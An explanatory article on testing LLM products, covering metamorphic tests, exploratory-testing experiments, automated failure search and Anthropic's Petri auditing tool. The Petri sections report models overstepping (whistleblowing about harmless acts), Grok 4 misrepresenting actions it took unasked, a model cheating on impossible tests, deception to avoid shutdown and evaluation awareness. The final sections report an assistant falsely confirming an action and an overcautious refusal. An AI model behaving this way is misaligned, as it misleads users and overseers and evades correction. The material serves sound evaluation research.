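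*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses the usual notation, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, which means that if the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. A test fails when Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not. In the sine example, Rᵢ is that the two angles add up to 180 degrees, and Rₒ is that their sines are equal. For the document assistant, Rᵢ could be that two questions mean the same thing, and Rₒ that their answers agree.

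The relation can also involve the documents. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) altered the documents, the retrieved passages or the search settings of a document-answering system in 11 ways. The answer should have stayed the same unless the relevant facts changed, in which case it should have reflected the change. The researchers used only questions that the system answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. They took 300 questions from each of five datasets and ran 28,500 altered versions in all.

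The system broke the relation in 4.9 to 10.2 per cent of cases on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after the search step. In one case, the researchers changed only where the software split a document into pieces. Before the change, the system correctly gave a minor ankle sprain as the obstacle a runner called Emily had faced in training for a marathon. Afterwards, it answered that she had struggled to balance running with a full-time job. In another case, the researchers added a statement that contradicted a document's information about a yoga studio's new classes, and the system repeated its old answer word for word. Contradictory statements caused the most violations, up to 27.6 per cent on one dataset.

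Those rates may not carry over to other products. Kim and colleagues tested one design with one model, GPT-5-mini, and by default the search step passed on only a single passage, which leaves little room for error. The method did well on the dataset with answers in ordinary language, where it caught 89 per cent of the wrong answers and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. Its perfect scores on the four financial datasets are much less informative. The original answers there were single numbers known to be right, so checking that a number had stayed the same was almost the same as checking that it was correct.

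A metamorphic test misses consistent errors. If the assistant gives £165 for Oslo however the tester words the question, the answers agree and the test passes. A badly chosen relation can also make a good answer look wrong. One relation in the Ministry of Testing article is that negating the key words of a prompt should reverse the meaning of the output. That works for a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. But Meta AI listed the benefits of running when told that running is good for health, and again when told that it is not. This was correct, since contradicting a fact doesn't change it, and the article counts the consistency in Meta AI's favour.

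### Rerunning a finding and turning it into a regression test

The invented session ended with one wrong reply to the prompt containing the false claim. That reply could be a rare failure or what most employees would get. To find out, the tester reruns the prompt many times, each in a new conversation, and counts the failures. TMAP recommends reporting the share of acceptable replies instead of the result of any one run.

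Suppose the tester runs each version of the question 50 times. The assistant gets six answers wrong when the question includes the false claim and none wrong when it doesn't. The error rate with the claim is therefore 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24 per cent. If the false claim made no difference, all six errors would occur with that version only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so chance is now a poor explanation. The tester should leave the original wrong reply out of the count, because it prompted the test and including it would make the fault look more common than it is.

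The Oslo question might fail all 50 times because the search step misses the same line every time. The two faults need different treatment, even if each first appeared as a single bad reply. Because the tester picked the prompts, neither figure is the failure rate for employees as a whole. 50 runs of one wording also show little about other wordings, so the tester should next try perhaps ten versions of the question, several times each.

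Once the developers have made a change, somebody has to check that it worked, because obvious remedies often fail. Kim and colleagues tried fetching more passages, using a stronger model and having a model pick out the most relevant evidence. They fixed only 43 per cent of the faults, counting a fault as fixed if at least one of the remedies tried on it worked.

To turn the finding into a regression test, the tester cuts the prompt down to the shortest version that still causes the fault and writes a rule for a correct reply. For the mileage question, the reply must tell the employee, in any wording, to get approval before the drive. The test should include a few rewordings of the question, in case the developers' fix works only for the original. It should also include questions about short drives, because a careless fix might make the assistant tell employees to get approval for every trip.

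A single run is not enough here, just as it wasn't for the gift question. If the fault still occurs in 12 per cent of replies, even a test that requires five correct replies in a row will pass 53 per cent of the time. Requiring 60 correct replies cuts the chance of passing to about 1 in 2,000. A team that can't do 60 runs after every small change could run the full test only for releases and changes of model.

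Because expert time is often scarcer than computer time, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends using one expert review session to produce several test cases and reference answers that the team can keep. A fix can pass those tests and still break something elsewhere. Bach had testers check each fix and then explore the surrounding area for anything it had broken.

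### How teams do this in practice

There is little published evidence on how teams explore their own AI products. Magalhaes and colleagues analysed 99 reports by third-year software engineering students in 21 teams. Each team built an application that relied on a language model for an essential function, such as suggesting recipes or outfits. Manual exploratory testing, guided by a charter or a set of goals, was the approach students reported most often, followed by ad hoc testing and then scripted testing. Most teams combined several methods. Students relied largely on exploration, user reviews and changes to the prompt to find and manage hallucinations, such as ingredients that weren't in the user's photograph. They could seldom trace these errors to a fault in the code.

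This ranking is weak evidence about professional practice. The course had taught exploratory testing and marked students on their testing, and up to six reports could describe the same project. The researchers don't give a count for each method. Exploratory and ad hoc testing also seem hard to tell apart. One student, quoted to illustrate exploratory testing, wrote that "we mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results". An example of ad hoc testing describes entering prompts and judging by hand whether the responses were relevant, which is much the same activity.

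Professionals also start informally. Twelve of the 19 whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 began with "vibe checks", and only three of them could explain clearly what they did. One of the three, the designer of a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters, read the results aloud and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another participant used informal prompting to decide what to look for, then generated many more replies with different models and settings for users to rate. The researchers argue that such judgements are a necessary response to how language models behave, and that teams need help to make them more systematic. The study can't show how common these practices are, because it had only 19 participants, recruited mainly through professional networks and social media.

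Individual users do something similar when they choose a model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82 per cent had tested models informally with their own prompts. Most often they tried tasks from their own work or compared models side by side. The researchers then rewrote coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had judge models compare the answers from each user's point of view. In several comparisons, this changed which model was preferred. That is a reason to have different kinds of people explore a product, although the judge models were only a stand-in for real users.

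Eleven of the professionals interviewed were trying to turn their informal checks into reusable tests, and most were not yet satisfied with the result. A team with a reusable test still has to decide what to do when its product fails. One participant's team measured how well its product's answers were supported by customers' documents. When the participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered.

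## Does exploratory testing find more than scripted testing?

In two experiments on ordinary software, exploratory testers found about as many faults as testers who had written test cases beforehand, and took much less time. In a third, the scripted testers had to write their cases during the session, and the exploratory testers found more than four times as many faults. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a language model, so it is unclear which of these results carry over to AI systems.

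### Three experiments on a text editor

All three experiments used jEdit, an open-source text editor, and the researchers added faults to those it already had. Juha Itkonen and two colleagues published the first experiment in 2007. In it, 79 software engineering students spent 90 minutes testing one set of features by exploring and 90 minutes testing another with test cases they had written in advance. *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (Itkonen, 2011) gives averages of 7.0 faults per student for exploring and 6.4 for test cases. The p-value was 0.088, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 fewer faults per student when exploring to 1.4 more. The experiment therefore didn't establish an advantage for exploring, though there could be a modest one.

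Many of the students had complained about the time limit. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students, fewer features and no time limit. Testing with test cases found slightly more defects, but the difference was again not significant. Writing the test cases took 14 hours on average.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues got a very different result in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014). They split 46 students and 24 practitioners into two equal groups, one for each approach, and gave everybody a single 90-minute session. The scripted testers had to both write and run their test cases in that time, whereas the students in the 2007 study had spent an average of seven hours writing theirs beforehand.

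| Average per tester | 2007 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, exploratory | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Faults found, scripted | 6.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Hours spent, exploratory | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Hours spent, scripted (with writing) | 8.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| False reports, exploratory | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| False reports, scripted | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Afzal and colleagues think the time spent writing test cases plausibly explains the conflicting results, and the earlier figures support this. Their testers worked on one of the two sets of features from 2007, where students had averaged 6.3 faults by exploring and 5.4 with test cases. Compared with those averages, the explorers in 2014 did somewhat better, while the scripted testers found two thirds fewer faults. The testers were different people, but that alone is unlikely to have lowered only the scripted testers' results.

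A team with 90 minutes and no test cases should therefore explore. A team that already has decent cases can expect to find about as much by running them as by exploring. It can also reuse them, and over ten runs the seven hours spent writing them come to 42 minutes a run. However, none of the experiments covered a second run, which would mostly check for faults the team already knew about.

### Do the two approaches find different faults?

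Practitioners often recommend using both approaches because each suits different purposes. In *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017), the practitioners who gave ratings favoured scripts for checking requirements and reproducing faults, and exploration for finding unknown faults.

The 2014 results seem to support this. About 35 per cent of the faults that exploratory testers found appeared only with a combination of two or more inputs, against 21 per cent for scripted testers, and the exploratory testers also found a larger share of serious faults. But with no time limit, faults that needed a combination of inputs made up 46 per cent of those found by exploring and 51 per cent of those found with test cases. The scripted testers in 2014 probably had time to write only simple cases.

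In the replication, the students found 40 different faults by exploring and 44 with test cases, but only 46 altogether. So they found 38 both ways, two only by exploring and six only with test cases. This gives little reason to use both methods, at least when the same people, trained in the same techniques, do all the testing and write their own cases. The faults found with an outsider's benchmark might overlap much less with those a product's own testers find.

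The approaches did differ in false reports, which include duplicates, incomprehensible reports and reports of faults that didn't exist. In both student experiments, scripted testers each filed about one more false report than exploratory testers, a significant difference. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following a test case report every mismatch with it without thinking about the cause. The 2014 experiment adds little here because the difference was not significant and the paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives the explorers 27 false reports in total, but 44, the same number as the scripted testers, when it counts students and practitioners separately.

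### Were the testers skilled enough?

Michael Bolton thinks the 2007 experiment is a poor test of exploration. In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Bolton points out that 63 of the 79 students had never tested software and that the paper mentions no training in exploratory testing. Bolton argues that novice jugglers would probably drop about as many balls as knives. Other objections are that the students had only one round of testing, that the researchers counted faults and ignored whatever else the testers learned, and that they left the seven hours of writing out of their measure of efficiency.

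Bolton is right about the seven hours. When Itkonen and Mäntylä included the writing time in the replication, the rate was 1.5 faults an hour for exploratory testing and 0.33 for test cases. The point about training is only partly right. Itkonen and Mäntylä report that both groups of students had been taught exploratory testing, though only in a single 90-minute course lecture, which isn't enough to make anyone skilled at it. But the students were also novices at writing test cases, so their inexperience may have held back both approaches.

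The practitioners in the 2014 experiment had tested software for four years on average. Those who used exploratory testing found an average of 10 faults, compared with 7.5 for the students who used it. Among those who used test cases, practitioners averaged 2.6 faults and students 1.4. Neither difference between practitioners and students was statistically significant, but only 12 practitioners used each approach, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also can't show how experienced exploratory testers would compare with experienced testers who had good test cases ready.

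Bolton also asks what else the explorers might have found with seven more hours. In the replication, students who explored for longer found hardly any more faults (a correlation of 0.03), while those who spent longer running test cases found more (0.45). But the students chose their own hours, and weaker testers may have needed longer, so this doesn't prove that extra exploring is useless.

The hardest objection to answer is that testers had only one session in each of the three experiments. Exploratory testers are supposed to learn from each session where to look in the next.

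### Does it matter who explores?

Individual testers missed most of the faults. In the replication, each student covered all the features in two sessions, one for each approach, and found fewer than 12 faults on average, while the whole class found 46. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of earlier experiments that concluded that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques. This suggests that a team that can run only one more session would gain more from a new tester than from a new method.

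It may help if that person knows the subject. Itkonen also watched eight professional testers at work and analysed how they recognised failures. They drew variously on knowledge of the users' field, of the system and of software in general. Of the failures they recognised from knowledge of the field, 80 per cent were either visible at once or took a single action to trigger. An expert in the field with little testing experience could probably trigger most of these, but a skilled tester without that knowledge might see one and not recognise it as a failure. About a fifth of all the failures turned up while the tester was checking something else.

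Evidence on language models is thinner and mostly concerns red teaming. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event that brought clinicians and technical experts together. The technical experts had sophisticated ways of provoking bias but struggled to define an appropriate medical answer, while many clinicians did not clearly understand how often or how badly models go wrong. These observations are a good reason to pair the two groups, but they don't show how many more faults a pair finds.

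Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 graduates of regional South Korean universities to draw out stereotypes about such graduates from language models. The participants drew on their own experience of discrimination to probe for bias. Because all of them belonged to the stereotyped group, the study can't show whether outsiders would have found less. In earlier work cited in the paper, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A tester's background can therefore affect both which faults come up and what counts as a fault. Participants also reported that the work caused stress and negative thoughts about their group.

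Many red teams lack this variety. None of the 22 researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites a finding that most red teamers employed by companies know little about subjects such as linguistics, law and ethics. Giving an automated tester an invented persona can add variety, but *PersonaTeaming* (2025) warns that personas fall far short of real expertise and can be stereotypical.

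### What carries over to AI systems?

The missing experiment would test the same AI product with exploratory testing and with a fixed test set, on equal budgets, and have independent experts count the faults each found. A pilot by the US standards agency NIST used similar methods. It put seven applications from five organisations through model testing, red teaming and field testing, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. But the aim was to combine the results into a fuller picture of each application, not to find out which kind of testing reveals more (NIST, 2025).

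The result most likely to carry over to language models is that writing good test cases takes far longer than starting to explore. Running the cases takes less effort with a language model, because a computer can put thousands of questions to it overnight, whereas the students worked through theirs by hand. That favours scripted testing if the computer can also mark the answers, which it often can't. One student quoted by Magalhaes and colleagues had written the test cases in advance but still had to read every output to see whether it followed the prompt.

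The jEdit testers also had a good oracle in the editor's user guide, and the researchers counted a fault only if they could reproduce it. With an AI system, that rule would exclude real faults that occur in one reply in 20. Without the rule, testers could fill their reports with doubtful cases, especially if they had no document to check against. Exploratory testers might no longer file fewer false reports than scripted testers if the rule were dropped or there were no such document.

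Varying outputs are a problem for scripted tests too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each prompt as having its own unknown probability of failure, so prompts that have all passed a few runs can still differ greatly in how often they fail. The paper proposes using a few early runs to predict which of the remaining prompts are most likely to fail, then running those prompts more times. The test is then no longer purely scripted, because the choice of which prompts to rerun depends on earlier results.

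### How many faults have the testers missed?

Two testers who work separately can estimate how many faults they have both missed from the overlap in their findings. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and checks what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one tester finds 20 distinct faults in a chatbot, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second tester found six of the first tester's 20 faults, or 30 per cent. If the second tester also found 30 per cent of all the faults, the total is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. In general, if the testers find n₁ and n₂ faults with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Together, these two testers found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different faults, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

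The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. With five faults in common it would be 60, and with seven, 43. The testers also have to decide which of their findings are the same fault. If one reports a false refund policy for gifts and the other a false policy for wedding lists, there may be no line of code they can check to tell whether these are one fault or two.

A more serious problem is that some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose a chatbot has 120 faults, of which 20 are obvious and 100 obscure. Each tester has a 50 per cent chance of finding any obvious fault and a 10 per cent chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each will find ten of each kind, and both will find the same five obvious faults and one obscure fault. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 6, or about 67, little more than half the true number. The testers would think 33 faults remained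 when there were 86.

The formula's estimate is too low because conspicuous faults are overrepresented in the first tester's list, and the second tester is also likely to find those. The second tester finds 30 per cent of that list but only 17 per cent of all the faults, whereas the formula assumes the two rates are the same. With AI systems, a fault can be obscure just because it rarely occurs, even if anyone who saw it would recognise it. Testers who share ideas as they work also find more of the same faults, which lowers the estimate further.

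Testers with very different expertise can cause the opposite error. If a lawyer finds mostly legal mistakes and an engineer finds mostly failures of the search step, few faults will appear on both lists, and the estimate may be far too high. If no faults appear on both, the formula gives no estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of what AI agents did. It sets out six conditions for using the method this way and tests it only on synthetic data.

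A team that wants an estimate should therefore give two testers the same charter and keep their notes apart until both have finished, even though both will spend time finding some of the same faults. A team that only wants to find as many faults as possible would do better to choose testers with different backgrounds and assign them different parts of the product.

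## Can software do the exploring?

Software can find failures quickly and cheaply, but the published tools still rely on people to decide where to look and to interpret the results. Each tool repeatedly proposes an input, runs the system being tested on it, grades the output and uses the grade to choose the next input. In Kaner's telephone example, people chose the next input.

### Searching for failures

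*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool tested partly on a BMW assistant that recommends places to drivers. The tool represents every possible request as a set of features. Content features include the type of place, the cuisine and the minimum rating, and style features include politeness and slang. Perturbations include missing words, fillers like "hm", and similar-sounding words that speech recognition might confuse. The tool picks a value for each feature, for example a bar, Italian, rated 4, polite and unperturbed. A language model then turns the values into a request: "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

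The 13 features used for navigation have more than 11 million combinations, which would take almost two years to run at five seconds each. STELLAR uses an evolutionary algorithm to test a small fraction of them. It starts with 20 random combinations and grades the assistant's replies. It then builds new requests from those that got the worst replies, by swapping features between two requests or changing a feature at random. For instance, an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 can become a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. The requests with the worst replies go into the next round, and the search stops after a set time, which was three hours for navigation.

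Each reply gets two grades between 0 and 1. A formula compares the recommended place with the request, so a Chinese restaurant scores badly if the driver asked for an Italian one. A judge model grades the text of the reply, with weights of 0.55 for relevance, 0.30 for brevity and 0.15 for offering a next step. A reply counts as a failure if either grade is below 0.75. A relevant but very wordy reply scores 0.70, so the failure totals include faults of style as well as wrong recommendations.

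The team also tested an open-source navigation assistant and sent unsafe requests to six chatbots. Overall, STELLAR found about 2.5 times as many failures as random inputs and other automated methods did in the same time.

A specialist with seven years' experience of testing such systems then reviewed the nine types of failure that the methods had together found in the BMW assistant. Six had often appeared in earlier testing, a seventh had appeared in another form, and two were new. In one of the new types, the assistant mistook a garbled word for part of a place's name. In the other, it showed drivers technical text, such as the name of a search filter. STELLAR found 83 per cent of the failures of the first new type and 60 per cent of the second. The simpler methods found the rest, so a team without an evolutionary algorithm might also have discovered both types.

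### More failures or more kinds of failure?

A search that builds on its own successes tends to produce many versions of the same failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) presents a version called STELLAR-D that rewards variety. It keeps an archive of failures that differ from one another, and gives each new request an additional score for its distance from everything in the archive. It measures distance using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings. In each round, the software also replaces some of the least productive requests. The basic version uses random replacements, while the "greedy" version draws a batch of random candidates for each place and takes the one furthest from the archive.

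To measure variety, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped those with similar requests and replies. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and calculated the share of groups that each sample covered. The table gives the average number of failures found in two hours, with the share of groups covered in brackets.

| System tested | Search for failures only | Greedy search for varied failures | Random inputs |
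|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given unsafe requests | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) | 77 (65%) |
| Open-source navigation assistant | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 50 (82%) |
| BMW navigation assistant | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 125 (94%) |
| Open-source car controls | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 25 (54%) |

Rewarding variety increased coverage on all four systems but reduced the number of failures found by between a quarter and almost half. The methods differed little on a fifth system, BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating by voice. The paper concludes that the two searches were comparable at detecting failures, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

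Random inputs did as well as the greedy search on coverage, averaging 78 per cent across all five systems. But they found fewer failures on most of the systems, so a team would have to run them for longer to collect the same number. Comparing equal samples shows how varied a given number of failures is, but not how many kinds of failure a team would find in two hours. The ordinary search's 207 failures may well include as many kinds as the greedy search's 120.

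A team looking for faults to fix should probably still prefer variety, since 50 wordings that trigger the same fault lead to only one fix. The ordinary search suits a team that already knows about a fault and wants many examples of it, perhaps for a regression test.

### Sorting failures into groups

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for a model's wrong answers to questions about facts, reasoning and programming, and groups them by the kind of mistake. It starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong. A second language model then writes new questions, either close variants of an earlier one or questions on topics unlike those covered so far. This second model can search the web and run code to establish the correct answer, and a judge model compares the tested model's answer with the correct one.

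The questions form a tree, with each new question attached to the one it came from. To choose where to add the next one, the software scores each branch v below a question u:

score(v) = p(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here p(v) is the share of new questions on branch v that the model got wrong, N(v) is the number of new questions tried there, and N(u) is the total number tried below u. The second term is larger for branches with few tries, and β sets how much it adds to the score. Suppose β is 0.5 and there have been 12 tries below u. A branch with six failures in ten tries scores 0.85, while one with a single failure in two tries scores 1.06. The software tries the second branch next, despite its lower failure rate, because two tries are too few to estimate that rate well.

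Once the search ends, a language model describes the error in each wrong answer. The software turns the question and this description into an embedding and groups failures whose embeddings are close together. Grouping by the question alone would mostly sort failures by subject. A language model then describes the weakness each group shares, using the group's most typical failures and some at its edge. Each failure at the edge comes with a similar question that the tested model got right, to keep the description of the weakness from being too broad.

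Huang and colleagues ran the tool on 12 models, with 100 tries starting from each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31 and 90 per cent of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. No test cost more than ten US cents on average.

The failures the tool found also formed more groups than the failures on the benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they formed 11 groups, compared with two for the benchmarks. For the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, they formed 19, compared with four. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and grouped them again. They report that only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both sources and many contained only failures the tool had found.

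They conclude that the tool uncovers many weaknesses that benchmarks miss. That is plausible, but the low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because the embeddings still depend partly on the text of the question. The same weakness can end up in two groups if the tool's questions differ from the benchmarks' in topic or wording. The groups also exclude between 32 and 51 per cent of the failures in five models for which the paper gives figures.

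### Auditing agents

Some faults appear only in a long exchange, or when a model has tools and some freedom to use them. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for finding these faults, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is much like a charter and describes in ordinary language what to investigate. A language model called the auditor then makes a plan and sets up a situation for the model under test, called the target. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and invents tools. If the target uses a tool to search a company's email, the auditor writes the emails that come back. It can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else.

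Afterwards, a judge model scores each transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying ones. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

The most surprising result concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic already knew that a model with powerful tools and permission to act independently might report its supposed employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. To study this, researchers gave models routine office tasks, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Models reported it less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved. But some also tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Testing only serious crimes would not have revealed this. Anthropic suggests the models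 were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends it back for rewriting if it is implausible. In a new comparison, two auditors from different companies ran every seed instruction on each target, and three judges scored every transcript. When researchers read the transcripts behind Grok 4's high score for deceiving users, they found that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

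In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help keep the tool independent of any AI developer. Petri's third version, released at the same time, connects it to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

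### Does the explorer share the target's blind spots?

If the model that writes the questions has learned the same false fact as the model under test, it may record that as the correct answer, and the test will miss the error. The risk is greatest when the models are closely related. In the BMW navigation tests, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the requests and judged the text of the replies, and GPT-4o was one of the models behind the assistant.

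Huang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on one explorer by repeating part of the experiment with two others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 32 per cent of the questions wrong on average when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and 46 per cent when Llama 3.3 70B did. So an explorer from another company can find failures, even if it is weaker than the model it tests. But a weaker model may write more faulty questions, which would inflate the 46 per cent figure. GPT-5.2's failures formed ten groups in both cases, but the paper doesn't show whether they were the same ten.

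Using several explorers doesn't help with a possibility that none of them covers. In a search like STELLAR's, the possibilities covered depend largely on who lists the features. Suppose the shop described its customers' questions by the type of item, the days since purchase and the customer's tone. Even after a week of searching these combinations, the software could find the false gift policy only if the language model happened to mention a gift when writing a request. An auditor can invent circumstances more freely, but the seed instruction still steers it towards certain behaviour.

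### How often is the judge wrong?

Judges' measured performance varies with what they have to judge. The BMW researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of true cases the judge catches. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 on unsafe replies, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car controls. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.71 means 29 per cent of the reported cases are wrong and the judge misses 29 per cent of the true ones.

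People don't fully agree on such replies either. When ten BMW employees rated 30 navigation replies, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62 for relevance but 0.43 for brevity. Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. We can hardly expect a judge to match people closely on a quality they see differently.

Huang and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it compared each answer with a reference answer. Five annotators agreed with it on every reply they checked. They also found that about 6 per cent of the questions had no clear answer and about 6 per cent had a wrong reference answer. Wrong reference answers matter more for a strong model than for a weak one, because they make up a larger share of its apparent failures. In a later comparison, GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on 29 per cent of the tool's questions. If 6 per cent of the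 questions in that comparison had wrong reference answers, they could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

Anthropic's announcements of Petri and Petri 2.0 give no figure for how well the judge models agree with people. Using three judges from different companies makes the scores less dependent on one model's tendencies, but the judges may still make the same mistakes.

A search also makes a judge's errors more common among its results. It moves towards inputs whose replies get bad grades, whether the reply really failed or the judge wrongly marked down a good one. An operator can correct a failure rate for a judge's known errors if the outputs are a random sample, but here the errors affected which inputs were selected. Somebody therefore has to read the failures, or at least a sample from every group, before developers start work on them.

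### Do artificial scenarios resemble real use?

Unrealistic details in a scenario can cause evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. The changes in Petri 2.0 cut the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47 per cent. The researchers counted cases where a model's reasoning mentioned being in a test, so they don't know how far the changes reduced unstated awareness.

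Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from a real coding session, and asked it to pick out the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would mistake the audit for the real session about half the time. The judge made that mistake in 4.6 per cent of the comparisons, and in 32.8 per cent when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code.

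The more realistic audits did not significantly change what the target did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program that could never pass its tests, without editing the tests, and it cheated about as often as in the less realistic audits. This is some evidence that unrealistic audits can still be informative, but it comes from 50 audits of each kind on one model. A model might also change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, and few audits are that convincing.

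Sometimes the situation itself reveals that it is a test. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, adding real prompts and code left the share of successful deceptions near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15 per cent, and doing both raised it to 19 per cent. But a scenario can look like a test and still be realistic, since the judge also tended to mistake real conversations with harmful requests for the test when the alternative was an ordinary coding session.

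Longer chats have proved harder to make realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving the auditor a tool for writing humanlike prompts did not make audits for sycophancy more realistic, although the individual prompts were harder to tell from real ones. For coding agents, an add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with its actual system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs explains that the auditor then interacts with the target as a human user would. Comparing audits with replayed real conversations more directly tests whether the audits predict behaviour in use.

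For most products, a more common problem is that the software may find failures that no user will ever meet. One group of failures found for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a technique for studying molecules with unpaired electrons, which matters to a laboratory but not to a shop. BMW's researchers reduced this problem by basing the style features on real conversations and asking the company's experts how drivers phrase requests. But the search still combines those features in whatever way produces failures, even if drivers would rarely do so.

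### What human testers still add

People made several of the decisions in these studies. They wrote Petri's seed instructions, chose the features for the in-car assistants, and decided how much brevity should count. Software grouped the car-control failures, and the BMW specialist then judged whether they were realistic and merged related groups until six types remained. In one type, the assistant refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang for a threat. In another, it confirmed that it had turned the headlights off when it had not.

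People also noticed when a score was misleading. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material, and not because their behavior had improved.

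None of this evidence shows how many faults a skilled tester would find that the software misses. Sorokin and colleagues compared their searches with random inputs and other automated methods, and Huang and colleagues compared theirs with benchmarks and two other automated tools. Nobody in these studies gave human testers the same product and the same number of hours as the software. The closest comparison is the BMW specialist's review, in which earlier testing had already found most of the failure types that the software produced. But the review covered only failures that the software had found, so it could not reveal any that only the testers knew about. A company with a good record of past faults could fill part of this gap with little effort by running one of these tools on an old version of its product and counting how many of the known faults it finds.

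## Can failures in use be predicted before release?

Failures in use can be predicted to some extent. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now takes conversations that users had with an earlier one, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error of these forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 faults per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of ten or more, and in the one blinded trial the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

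OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. All of its requests came from real users, unlike those that STELLAR generates. A small operator like the shop could use the same idea before moving its chatbot to a new model. It could replay last month's conversations, including those about gifts, and check the new replies against its policy page. It should disconnect the tool that issues refunds before starting the replay.

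### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
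3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge model's instructions for each fault, and count. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations, and compare the results with the forecasts.

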